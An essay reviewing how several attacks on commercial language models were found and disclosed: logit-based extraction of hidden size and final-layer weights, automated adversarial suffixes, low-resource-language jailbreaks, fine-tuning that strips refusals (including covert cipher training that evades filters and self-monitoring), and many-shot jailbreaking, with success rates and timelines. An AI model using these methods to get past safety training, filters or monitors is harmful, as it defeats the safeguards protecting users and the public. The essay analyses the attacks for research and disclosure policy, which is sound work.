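The team first tested the method on six open models, whose weights are public, so the results could be checked. For five of them, the method found the hidden size to within one. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, because at normal precision the model's hidden vectors vary in only 757 directions. The recovered matrices differed from the true ones by a root-mean-square error of between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for random weights.

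To calculate this error, the team first chose the G that best fitted the true matrix. A wrong matrix would still fit badly, because fitting each column of W means matching v values with only h adjustable numbers.

The same check on OpenAI's models required the true weights of Ada and Babbage, which OpenAI had. The error was below 0.0007. OpenAI also confirmed that all five hidden sizes were exactly right.

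OpenAI was more involved in this case than in most disclosures. One author, Eric Wallace, worked there, and the company gave permission before the team extracted anything. The team picked these five models because they were the only production models for which it could get permission. It lists Google's PaLM-2 among the vulnerable models but reports no attack on a Google model.

The team published the sizes of the three older models, which OpenAI had since retired. At OpenAI's request it withheld the two gpt-3.5-turbo sizes, and it never ran the full-matrix attack on those models or on babbage-002. The researchers later found that logits can also reveal which kind of normalization a model uses. They confirmed this on Ada and Babbage but could not try it on GPT-3.5 because they had already deleted the data.

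### From December 2023 to March 2024

The authors' blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), dates the idea to 2020. They saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on the APIs of commercial language models. They had a working attack in November. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable and several popular ones that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked on them.

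Google changed its API after "a standard 90-day disclosure period", and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The post does not date Google's change. If the 90 days had run out by 3 March, the first notices went out by about 4 December 2023. Both companies took about the full 90 days, although neither needed customers to install anything.

Morris and colleagues had already described a weaker way to recover log-probabilities in 2023, and two works by others, published during the notification window, used procedures much like the team's. The linear algebra was textbook material, so the only part of the method left to keep secret was the idea of combining it with log-probability recovery.

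Both vendors restricted customers' use of logit bias and log-probabilities together. Anthropic's API had never offered logit bias, so this attack did not work on it.

OpenAI's customers noticed the change when their programs stopped working as before. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, one customer traced it to 3 March, reporting that the bias still affected the text the model generated but no longer changed the log-probabilities the API returned. This customer had been adding a bias of 100 to a few chosen tokens so that the API would return log-probabilities only for those. Someone grading multiple-choice answers could use this method to see how strongly the model favoured each letter.

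By then, OpenAI's API returned the 20 most likely tokens instead of five, as a user pointed out in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*. This helps only if the tokens a developer needs are among the 20. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a developer using a later model, gpt-4o-mini, to sort headlines into categories asked for the log-probabilities of the category names. Another user replied that OpenAI seemed to be preventing this so that nobody could steal its models.

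Developers have also asked Google to add logit bias to the Gemini API. In the thread *We need a logit_bias parameter* on Google's forum, someone replied that they would pass this on as a feature request. It is unknown whether the API lacked the option because of the 2024 attack.

### The second paper

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, started from the same fact about the last layer. They queried a newer version of gpt-3.5-turbo between 1 and 19 February 2024, while the other team was still waiting to publish, and put the cost at under $1,000. It is unknown whether they warned OpenAI.

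OpenAI's API sometimes returned different numbers for the same query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. The researchers used the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens to identify which copy had answered. They collected nearly 6,000 logit vectors this way, and the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th.

They nevertheless estimated the hidden size at about 4,096, arguing that developers usually choose powers of two and that faulty outputs can only make the size look larger. With 504 corrupted outputs, a model with a hidden size of 4,096 would appear to have one of 4,600. From that size, they guessed that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, like most known models with the same hidden size.

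The first half of this argument is weak, though the second is sound. Babbage-002, one of OpenAI's own models, has a hidden size of 1,536, and two of the LLaMA models have sizes of 5,120 and 6,656, none of which is a power of two. A size of 4,608, three times babbage-002's, would fit the raw measurement even if no outputs were corrupted. The measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650, and 4,096 is a guess below that limit.

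The public has an unconfirmed number for gpt-3.5-turbo, while the confirmed numbers, for slightly different versions, remain secret. Carlini's team published more about the weights themselves, since it recovered two whole matrices and checked them. Finlayson's team only outlined how someone might approximate the matrix, and spent more of its paper on other possible uses of the h-dimensional space.

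"Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information" mainly suggests using the leak for auditing. The space that a model's logits occupy differs from one model to another and changes with even small updates to the last layer, so it can serve as a signature. If a model's logits change but the space stays the same, the vendor has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes completely, the vendor has probably retrained all of it. An auditor could also catch a company selling access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use, though a little fine-tuning would hide the violation. For these reasons, Finlayson and colleagues call the leak a possible "feature" that vendors might choose to keep.

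### Is one layer a harm?

The recovered layer is of little use on its own. For LLaMA 7B, W has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, which is less than 2% of the model, and a chatbot can't run without the rest. The attack also doesn't work one layer further down, because it depends on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication, which the earlier layers are not. Carlini's team saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the layer and thought that extending the attack directly to the whole model would probably fail.

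Both teams also compared their attacks with distillation, which needs no special API options. Finlayson's group argued that knowing the hidden size does not help a competitor improve its own model. Carlini's group left open whether attacks like theirs pose a greater threat than distillation.

There are three reasons to consider the leak harmful. The layer's width gives a rough idea of the model's total size, which vendors withhold partly for competitive reasons. The layer also makes full logit vectors cheaper to collect, by up to 100 times for some models, because an attacker who knows the h-dimensional space needs only h logits to calculate the other tens of thousands for a new prompt. Full vectors help with distillation and with reconstructing hidden prompts, though both were already possible. Finally, the attack showed that precise weights could leak from a commercial model, which many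 researchers, including some of its authors, had doubted.

The harm was small. A rival might learn something about OpenAI's costs from the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, but would still have to train its own model. Customers who lost a useful feature were affected more directly than OpenAI was.

### What restricted APIs still reveal

The changes of March 2024 made the attack more expensive but left the vulnerability in place. Any model whose hidden size, h, is smaller than its vocabulary still produces logits in an h-dimensional space. To remove the vulnerability, a vendor would have to change the architecture, for example by adding a wider, non-linear step before the output, which makes the model slower to run. Disguising the hidden size by adding random noise in extra dimensions takes less computation. In a test, the team used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024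 instead of 768.

The attack can work without log-probabilities if the API accepts a logit bias. If the model always writes its top-scoring token, the attacker can gradually raise another token's bias until the model outputs it instead, and the bias needed equals the gap between the two logits. The best version Carlini and colleagues tested took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the original attack, and was somewhat less precise. Using a simpler version, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the output space of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $16,384, compared with $512 when log-probabilities are available. They thought OpenAI was relying on this inefficiency for protection. But the larger sum is a one-time expense for each model, because the result can be shared and makes every later query cheaper. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs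 from an API without logit bias.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues later showed, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, that 20 log-probabilities from a single API call are enough to identify the number format a vendor uses for a model's logits. The method doesn't recover any weights. Computers can store a number in 32 bits or, to save memory, in 16 or 8, and each format can represent only certain values. Converting logits to log-probabilities with softmax shifts them all by the same constant, so the researchers searched for a shift that would turn all 20 log-probabilities back into values that a given format allows. They found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 used 32 bits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format.

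*What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers, using only a model's top logits, could predict features of a user's input that the query had not asked about. Accuracy fell when the classifiers used only what a standard API returns, but it stayed above chance for many features, with the top 20 logits and as few as 100 data points. An application that shares a model's log-probabilities with outsiders may therefore reveal more about the input than the answer does.

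## Jailbreaks reported by university teams in 2023

The jailbreaks that university teams reported in the second half of 2023 were harder to deal with than the leak of logits, which OpenAI and Google could each stop by changing their own APIs. One team added computer-generated strings to forbidden requests, and another translated the requests into languages with little text online. Two other teams used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train away a model's refusals. All four teams told OpenAI before publishing, but only the first indicated when.

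### Transfer

An attack transfers if someone builds it on one model and it also works on another. This is familiar from image recognition, where a subtly altered picture that fools one classifier often fools others. Transfer matters for hosted language models because the most efficient attacks need the model's weights, which vendors keep secret. An attacker can instead search for an attack on a model that anyone can download, then type the result into a hosted chatbot.

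Nobody has settled why attacks transfer. One theory is that models trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns. Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at MIT, told WIRED that language models all learn from much the same text, downloaded from the same websites. Distillation may also contribute, since attacks tend to transfer well between a model and a copy trained on its outputs.

Jailbreaks that transfer between models are harder to disclose because no single company can fix the flaw for everyone. The maintainer of a software library can fix a bug, and everyone who uses the library can install the new version. Language models from different companies share no such code, so each vendor has to retrain its own model or filter its own traffic. None can stop an attacker from searching for new inputs on a downloaded copy of someone else's model. The finder has to tell several competitors,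 pick one publication date for all of them and decide how many smaller developers to include. Developers who find a jailbreak that also works on rivals' models have the same problem.

### Suffixes found by automatic search

Until 2023, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand, and attempts to generate them automatically had little success. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that automates the work by searching for a suffix, a string of tokens that the attacker adds to the end of a forbidden request.

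The search doesn't aim for any particular harmful answer. It tries to make the model open its reply by agreeing to the request, because a model that has begun by agreeing usually carries on. If x is the request, s the suffix and y the agreeable opening, the program tries to minimize

L(s) = −log p(y | x, s)

where p is the probability that the model writes y after reading x and s. The smaller L is, the likelier the model is to start by agreeing.

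There are too many possible suffixes to test them all, but with access to the weights, the program can estimate which replacement tokens at each position would reduce L the most. It tries a few hundred of these replacements, keeps the best one and repeats this for 500 rounds in the main experiments. To get one suffix that works for many requests, the researchers added up the losses for 25 requests. To make it more likely to transfer, they also added up the losses for several models.

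A suffix built on Vicuna 7B, an open model, worked on 98% of 100 new requests to that model, and one built on Meta's Llama 2 worked on 84%. The team had not planned to attack commercial chatbots. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zifan Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT while the researchers were discussing their results on Meta's model, and to their surprise it worked.

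They then tested hosted models on 388 requests that the search had not used:

| Model | No suffix | One suffix, built on four open models | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as successful if at least one of the four suffixes got an answer. The PaLM-2 figures also favor the attacker, because the team collected eight answers to each prompt from that model and counted a success if any of them was harmful. Elsewhere in the paper, Zou and colleagues give 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, without explaining why these differ from the table.

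The researchers doubted that newer models were really more resistant, although the table seems to show this. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so suffixes built on it should work unusually well against GPT-3.5. A fair test of Claude 2 would start from an open model trained on Claude 2's answers. Anthropic's chat interface also seemed to apply an input filter that its API did not. When one researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that GPT-3.5 still refused, the model answered nearly all of them.

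The record of the case is as follows:

- Found: by researchers at Carnegie Mellon, the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and the Bosch Center for AI, on an unknown date.
- Reported: to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The paper gives no date, but Metz (2023) wrote in the *New York Times* that the team told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "earlier in the week" of publication.
- Window: a few days at most, since the paper came out on a Thursday.
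- Response: OpenAI, Google and Anthropic issued general statements about improving their defences. WIRED reported the following week that each had blocked the published strings. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* credits all four companies with "preliminary measures", without saying what Meta did.
- Published: 27 July 2023, with some of the suffixes. The team held back others.
- What followed: Zico Kolter, one of the authors, sent WIRED new strings that worked on both ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. "We have thousands of these," he said.

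Not all the blocks were in place on the day of publication. Willison (2023), a programmer, ran one of the printed strings against ChatGPT that day and it worked. With a 90-day window, the companies would have had the blocks in place by publication, but the window would have done much less about the vulnerability itself. The companies were blocking individual strings, and the team had released its search code, so anyone with suitable hardware could look for more. For the same reason, holding back a few suffixes was a weak precaution.

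Zou and colleagues argued that publishing in full was justified because the technique was simple, others would have found it, and hand-written jailbreaks were already common. This is reasonable for 2023, when the answers the jailbreaks produced were, according to WIRED, fairly generic. It also explains why the team saw little to gain by waiting, though a two-week delay would have done little harm.

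Kolter told Metz that there was "no obvious solution". Researchers had by then spent nearly a decade trying to stop similar attacks on image classifiers. The best defence they had found was adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it the correct response, but this made the classifiers less accurate on ordinary inputs.

The success rates in the table are for models from 2023 and can't be applied to those of 2026. More recent tests suggest that classifiers around a model have reduced jailbreaks but not eliminated them. But neither Anthropic's test of its Constitutional Classifiers nor Barton-Cooper and Gleave's count of universal jailbreaks measures suffix-search attacks separately.

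### Requests in languages the safety training missed

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, published in October 2023 by Yong, Menghini and Bach of Brown University, showed that an attacker could get past GPT-4's refusals without adding a special string to the prompt. The researchers took 520 harmful English requests that Zou's team had compiled, translated them into other languages with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4, and translated the replies back into English.

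The researchers chose twelve languages and grouped them by how much digital text and data exists for each. Low-resource languages have very little. Human annotators marked each reply as a bypass if GPT-4 engaged with the request, a rejection if it refused, or unclear. The team also calculated a combined rate for each group, counting a request as successful if it produced a bypass in any of the group's four languages.

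| Language group | Languages | Most successful language | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Guarani | 53.1% | 79.0% |
| Mid-resource | Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai, Hebrew | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| High-resource | Mandarin, Arabic, Italian, Hindi | 6.5% | 11.0% |
| English | | 1.0% | |

The widely quoted 79% success rate is based on four tries per attack, while the English baseline is based on one. The comparison between language groups is fairer because each group had four tries, and the low-resource languages still succeeded more than three times as often as the next group. With one try each, Zulu came close to the 55.8% success rate of the best hand-written jailbreak in the comparison.

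A reply counted as a bypass in this test if GPT-4 engaged with the request, even if the answer was not useful. Its answers were less detailed than those the hand-written jailbreak produced in English. About two thirds of the replies in Hmong and Guarani were unclear. In these, GPT-4 often named the language or translated the request into English without answering it. Sometimes it misunderstood the request, for example by taking a computer script for the script of a play.

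Yong and colleagues attribute the result to mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training did not cover. In their account, GPT-4 had learned enough Zulu in pretraining to answer, but its alignment training had concentrated on English and a few other major languages, so its refusals did not fully carry over. This explanation fits the results well, but the researchers could not confirm it because OpenAI does not disclose GPT-4's training data. They also used machine translation, so they could not tell how many failures came from bad translations.

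The flaw also affects people who aren't trying to evade safeguards. About 1.2 billion people speak low-resource languages, according to the paper, and they get weaker safeguards when they use a chatbot in their own language.

- Found: by the Brown team in 2023, in the June 2023 version of GPT-4.
- Reported: to OpenAI before publication, on an unknown date.
- Window: unknown.
- Response: unknown. There is no record of a reply from OpenAI or of a change made because of the report.
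- Published: October 2023, with the method in full, because anyone with access to a translation service could reproduce it.
- What followed: two other groups reported similar findings shortly afterwards. Yong and other colleagues surveyed research on multilingual safety in 2025, and *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) returned to the same attack. How the original test would come out on OpenAI's current models is unknown.

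Other vendors' models probably shared the weakness, since the other two groups found that language models generally were more likely to produce harmful content in these languages. Yong's team tested only GPT-4 and reported telling only OpenAI. This is not strictly a transfer attack, because the attacker doesn't build anything on another model. But the finder has the same difficulty, since every developer whose safety training examples are mostly in English may have the same gap.

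A vendor could partly fix this vulnerability with safety training in more languages, as the Brown team recommended, or by translating every prompt into English before filtering it. Translating is quicker, but its success would depend on the translation's quality.

### Ten examples and a fine-tuning service

OpenAI began offering fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023. Nasr's team used such a service to recover training data, while others tested whether fine-tuning could remove a model's refusals.

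Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples of harmful requests and answers, at a cost of less than $0.20. They tested the fine-tuned model on 330 requests that broke OpenAI's or Meta's usage rules, and had GPT-4 score each answer for harm from 1 to 5. The share of answers scoring 5, the most harmful, rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama 2, Meta's downloadable model, the share rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80% with 100.

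The researchers then looked for data that a filter would not catch. They wrote ten examples with no harmful content, designed to make the model put obedience first, and the share of harmful requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled rose from 0% to as much as 87.3%. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the share from 5.5% to 31.8%. Well-meaning customers could therefore weaken a model's safeguards without noticing, for example when adapting it to tutor schoolchildren.

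Qi and colleagues suggest that so few examples are enough because alignment training makes only relatively shallow changes to a model. Developers use thousands or millions of examples to teach refusal, but the attack on Llama 2 undid much of that training with ten examples and five updates to the weights.

OpenAI's screening of training data flagged none of the 100 harmful examples in the largest version of the attack. GPT-4 flagged all 100 when the team used it as a judge, so better screening was possible, but it flagged none of the ten obedience examples. Mixing 100 safety examples into the harmful data cut the share of worst-scoring answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%.

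A month later, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reported the same weakness in GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. (RLHF is a common form of alignment training that uses human ratings.) The team had access to GPT-4 fine-tuning through a testing programme run with OpenAI. They used a weaker open model with no safeguards to write the harmful answers for their 340 training examples. The fine-tuned GPT-4 answered 94.9% of the test requests, up from 6.8% before fine-tuning, and did about as well as the original on general benchmarks. The team estimated the total cost at under $245.

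The test had only 59 requests, and these figures represent 56 and four answers. It is doubtful whether three of the four requests that the original GPT-4 answered broke OpenAI's rules. One of them, for example, asked for an article promoting gambling. Neither point matters much because the effect is so large.

OpenAI responded by filtering some harmful prompts. The researchers found their method harder to rerun, but their training examples still passed OpenAI's checks.

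### Training data that looks harmless

In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi, Wei and colleagues then got past stricter screening. When they submitted harmful examples in plain English, OpenAI's system flagged 99% of them and rejected the job. They had more success with a two-stage method. They first used harmless examples to teach GPT-4 a cipher it had never seen, then submitted harmful requests and answers written in that cipher, along with examples of refusals. The harmful text looked like random letters to a filter that could not decode it.

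The fine-tuned model refused every harmful request in plain English, so a plain-English safety test after training would have found nothing wrong. When the requests were in cipher, it complied with 99.4% of them. An output classifier would have done little better than the screening of the training data, since GPT-4 without fine-tuning recognized only 4.2% of the encoded answers as harmful. Qi's obedience examples also looked harmless, but the resulting model gave its harmful answers in plain text, which an output classifier could catch.

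The model was less capable in cipher, scoring 80.5% on a set of school science questions after the first stage, close to GPT-3.5's ordinary performance. Because GPT-3.5 could not learn the cipher well enough to be useful, Halawi and colleagues expected stronger models to be easier to attack this way.

They also tried a defence in which the fine-tuned model judged its own encoded answers, and it identified 99.2% of them as harmful. A vendor could use the model to monitor itself this way, but an attacker could add training examples that teach it to give false verdicts.

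| | Qi and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues | Halawi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, 2023 | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-4, date unknown |
| Reported | To OpenAI, date unknown | To OpenAI, date unknown | To OpenAI, date unknown |
| Window | Unknown | Unknown | Over 90 days |
| Response | No confirmed change | Filter on some harmful prompts | No confirmed change |
| Published | October 2023, with code but without the harmful test requests | November 2023 | June 2024 |
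| What followed | Similar result on GPT-4 | Training examples still passed | Proposal to limit access to trusted partners |

OpenAI seems to have tightened its screening during this period. It flagged none of Qi's 100 harmful examples in 2023 and nearly all of Halawi's unencoded ones by June 2024. This is an inference, because the two teams used different examples and models and OpenAI has not confirmed a change. The public could not use Halawi's attack when the paper appeared, because OpenAI offered GPT-4 fine-tuning only to trusted commercial partners. Halawi's team thought such limits were a sensible compromise for models much stronger than any that people can download.

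Meta had no equivalent option for Llama 2, which anyone could download. In January 2026, when *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* appeared, researchers were still looking for ways to preserve a model's safeguards during fine-tuning. It is unknown whether the attacks of 2023 and 2024 would work against the fine-tuning services of 2026.

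## Many-shot jailbreaking, reported by a developer against its own model

On 2 April 2024 Anthropic published a jailbreak that worked on its own Claude 2.0 and on models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. The method, many-shot jailbreaking, fills a prompt with dozens or hundreds of invented conversations in which an AI assistant answers harmful questions, then ends with the question the attacker wants answered. Because Anthropic was both finder and vendor, it could change its own systems first and then pick the publication date, whereas the university teams of 2023 had to rely on vendors to act on their reports.

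### Long prompts and learning from examples

A model's context window is the most text it can process at once. At the start of 2023, windows held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the Anthropic blog post that announced the method. By the time of the post, some held 1,000,000 tokens or more, the length of several novels. Larger windows let customers ask about a whole contract or codebase, but they also let attackers send much longer prompts.

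Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call shots. If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model will usually supply the French. This is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, and the effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt.

Many-shot jailbreaking uses the same ability. A model writes whatever is likely to follow the text so far, so after a hundred conversations in which the assistant complies, it is likely to comply again. Alignment training prevents this when there are only a few examples. Two teams had already described short versions of the attack in 2023, and Anthropic's researchers studied what happened when the prompt could hold hundreds of examples.

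### What the team tested

The experiments are in a paper by Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, most of whom worked at Anthropic. They used an unreleased model without safety training to write harmful questions and answers, then measured how often Claude 2.0 answered new harmful questions after reading them. A classifier that agreed with human labels about 98% of the time decided whether each reply was a refusal. The version that Anil and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year gives these success rates:

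| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The longest of these prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 per example. At that rate, a 4,000-token window would hold about a dozen examples, too few to have much effect, while a million-token window would hold nearly 3,000.

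In another test, the team used up to 256 examples to try to make Claude 2.0 insult people who asked ordinary questions. It did so more than half the time with eight examples and more than 90% of the time with 256.

The evidence on other companies' models is narrower. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Claude 2.0 yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy. With about 128 examples, all five gave the undesirable answer nearly every time. This shows that the examples changed the models' behaviour, but answering "yes" to a personality question is much easier than writing usable instructions for a crime. The researchers left out Google's models because Google's API did not return the log-probabilities needed for the tests.

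Some of the researchers also tested the attack separately, with their own code, on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 examples, it succeeded against Claude 2.0 on 31% of 200 requests. The best method previously tested on that model reached 2%. The researchers call this an unofficial replication because they belonged to the same team.

The basic attack required API access because ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented conversation history. Filtering for speaker labels would offer little protection. The attack seemed to work better when the researchers changed the labels, possibly because the altered prompts looked less like the model's safety training data.

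The examples do not have to be about the same subject as the final question. Examples from several other categories still got Claude 2.0 to answer questions about deception, whereas examples about discrimination alone did not. An attacker could therefore seek information without already having similar material to put in the prompt. Anil and colleagues suggested that a long and varied enough prompt might work as a universal jailbreak.

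### The power law

The first few examples may make the model more likely to give a harmful answer without making it do so often enough to show up in a test. This could be why eight examples have almost no effect on the success rates in the table. The team therefore also measured the probability of particular harmful replies.

If P is the probability that the model gives such a reply, its negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is −log P. A high NLL means that the reply is unlikely, so it serves as a measure of resistance. The 2023 suffix search drove down the same kind of score for the opening words of an answer. Averaged over many questions, the NLL after n examples followed a power law:

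NLL = C n^(−a)

C sets the level of resistance, and the exponent a sets how fast the examples wear it down. Taking logarithms gives

log NLL = log C − a log n

so on a graph with logarithmic scales the results form a straight line with slope −a. The researchers call log C the intercept. Their full formula also adds a constant, K, which is the level of resistance that remains however many examples the attacker supplies.

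Suppose alignment training doubles C and leaves a at 0.5. To bring the resistance down to its old level, the attacker needs a new number of examples, m, for which

2C m^(−0.5) = C n^(−0.5)

Solving this gives m = 4n, so an attacker who needed 64 examples before the training now needs 256. In general, multiplying C by k multiplies the required number of examples by k^(1/a), so the same training is more effective when the exponent a is smaller. Adding the constant K to both sides doesn't change the answer.

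The quadrupling helps if the context window can't hold four times as many examples. But windows grew about 250-fold between early 2023 and April 2024. With an exponent of 0.5, C would have had to rise almost 16-fold to cancel that growth. Attackers can also lower C by adding another jailbreak to the prompt. At that exponent, halving C cuts the number of examples they need to a quarter.

Ordinary in-context learning also followed a power law on six harmless tasks, including trivia and logic questions. Anil and colleagues take this as evidence that it shares a mechanism with many-shot jailbreaking, which would make the attack hard to remove without also making the model worse at learning from legitimate examples. But different processes can follow power laws, so similar curves do not prove a shared mechanism.

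The paper includes a simplified model of how such a law could arise. Suppose one part of the network averages the signals from all n examples and passes the result to the layers that produce the answer. As n grows, the average approaches a fixed value, and the variance of its random error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Small errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the remaining effect on the answer is approximately proportional to the variance and also shrinks as 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1. The team did not test whether real models work this way.

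In tests, larger versions of Claude 2.0 had larger exponents, so fewer examples were enough to jailbreak them. This may not hold for every task, since a formula in which model size had no effect on the exponent fitted the results well on two question-answering benchmarks.

### Why training only delayed the attack

Anthropic tried two ways to train the vulnerability away. It first measured how the power law changed during ordinary alignment training, with both example answers and human ratings. C rose, so the model became less likely to answer a harmful question asked without examples, but the exponent did not fall.

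The researchers then trained models on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten harmful examples followed by a harmless reply. The models became more resistant, and again almost all the change was in C. After enough training on example answers, the model gave harmless replies by default, so adding harmless examples to the prompt no longer made a harmless reply more likely. Adding harmful examples still made a harmful reply more likely at about the same rate as before.

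In the post, Anthropic concluded that this training "merely delayed the jailbreak". Blocking it at every length would require a smaller exponent or a larger K, and neither kind of training achieved this. The team trained on at most ten examples and tested with at most about 30, so the conclusion about hundreds of examples assumes that the line stays straight. Anil and colleagues left open the possibility that a different kind of training might do better.

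### Warnings around the prompt

Anthropic had more success with changing the prompt before it reached the model. The post describes methods that classify and modify prompts, one of which cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2% in one case. The paper gives the same figures for a method that does no classifying. This method adds a paragraph before the user's text, warning the model that the question may be a trick, and a short reminder after it. The test used Claude 2.0 and prompts with 205 harmful examples.

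The team also tried putting 20 examples of Claude refusing harmful questions before the user's text, but this lowered the success rate only from 61% to 54%. The attack contained 205 examples of compliance, against just 20 refusals, and a defender would have to add more refusals as attackers wrote longer prompts.

The paper is inconsistent about which questions the 61% covers. The main text attributes it to the deception category, where the table above shows a success rate of 72.7% with 205 examples. An appendix describes 256 questions from all the categories, and the average of the four rates in the table is 59%, so the appendix is probably right. The inconsistency hardly matters because the drop to 2% is so large. A more serious limitation is that the researchers had not measured how the warnings affected responses to ordinary requests, and a model given a warning with every question may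 refuse more of the harmless ones.

### Who knew before publication

In 2023, Anthropic proposed a process for developers to warn one another of risks and share the mitigations they had found. It cited the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House as a reason for the process, which it wrote that it was testing with other laboratories. Its disclosure of many-shot jailbreaking is an early public example of a developer briefing its competitors in this way, although it is unknown whether Anthropic used the process it had been testing.

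- Found: by Anthropic's researchers and academic colleagues, on an unknown date. One of the models they attacked was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023, so some of the tests took place after that.
- Reported: to "many" providers of language models at a disclosure meeting, where the team presented its findings on mitigations as well as the attack. Anthropic also told academic researchers in confidence. It named none of them.
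- Window: unknown. Anthropic briefed the other developers "in advance" but did not give a date.
- Response: Anthropic had some mitigations in place by publication and was working on others. It did not specify which, so it is unknown whether they included the warning text. The other companies' responses are unknown.
- Published: 2 April 2024, with the method and results but without the data or code, which Anthropic kept private as proprietary.
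- What followed: other researchers published stronger versions of the attack and new defences.

The missing date matters because Anthropic had known about the flaw for as long as anyone and chose when to publish, while its competitors had only the time between the briefing and publication to prepare. A developer that reports a flaw in everyone's models can gain an advantage by being ready first. There is no sign that Anthropic sought such an advantage, and sharing its mitigations worked against gaining one. Microsoft, which reported the jailbreaks Crescendo and Skeleton Key in the same year, also had its own products to protect.

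### The case for publishing

Anthropic defended its decision to publish with several arguments, which are worth separating because they don't all lead to the same conclusion.

The method was simple, and the company reasonably expected others to discover it soon if they had not already. Short versions were already public, and developers were advertising long context windows. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) were studying how models learn ordinary tasks from many examples in the prompt, and found that large numbers of examples could override biases acquired in pretraining. That finding could easily have led others to try overriding refusals the same way.

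But publishing a method makes it available to everyone who might misuse it, which discovery by other researchers does not do. The argument also applies to nearly every simple jailbreak, including the suffix search of 2023, whose paper made it too. At most, it supports a short notification window, since the method won't stay secret for long. It does not show that a vendor should publish before its competitors have had time to respond.

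Anthropic also judged that the models of 2024 did not yet pose "truly catastrophic risks" but that later ones might, so it was better to work on jailbreaks while the stakes were low. The paper adds that hospitals, armies and other high-stakes users had hardly begun to deploy such models, and that the benefits of disclosure "currently outweigh" the risk that people would adopt the method widely.

Critics could object that a company is poorly placed to certify that its own products are harmless, and that fraud or disinformation can do serious damage without being catastrophic. The paper's own results suggest a stronger objection. If larger models are often more susceptible and training leaves the exponent unchanged, a method published against the weak models of 2024 may still work against later models that are dangerous. Anthropic would have to answer that defenders would use the intervening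 time better than attackers.

Anthropic's remaining argument was that publicity would speed up a fix. The major developers, which could change their own hosted models, had already heard about the flaw in private, so publication mainly informed outside researchers and smaller companies that Anthropic had not briefed. Outsiders went on to develop both defences and better attacks, and nobody can tell how quickly the developers would have found a solution on their own. Anthropic also hoped to encourage companies to share exploits openly with one another, but the private briefing did as much for that as the public post.

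The judgement about catastrophic risk is much harder to defend for the leading models of 2026. Since the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5, developers can no longer assume that the authorities will treat a working jailbreak as an academic matter. Anthropic's own safeguards for that model would make little sense if a jailbreak could do only minor harm.

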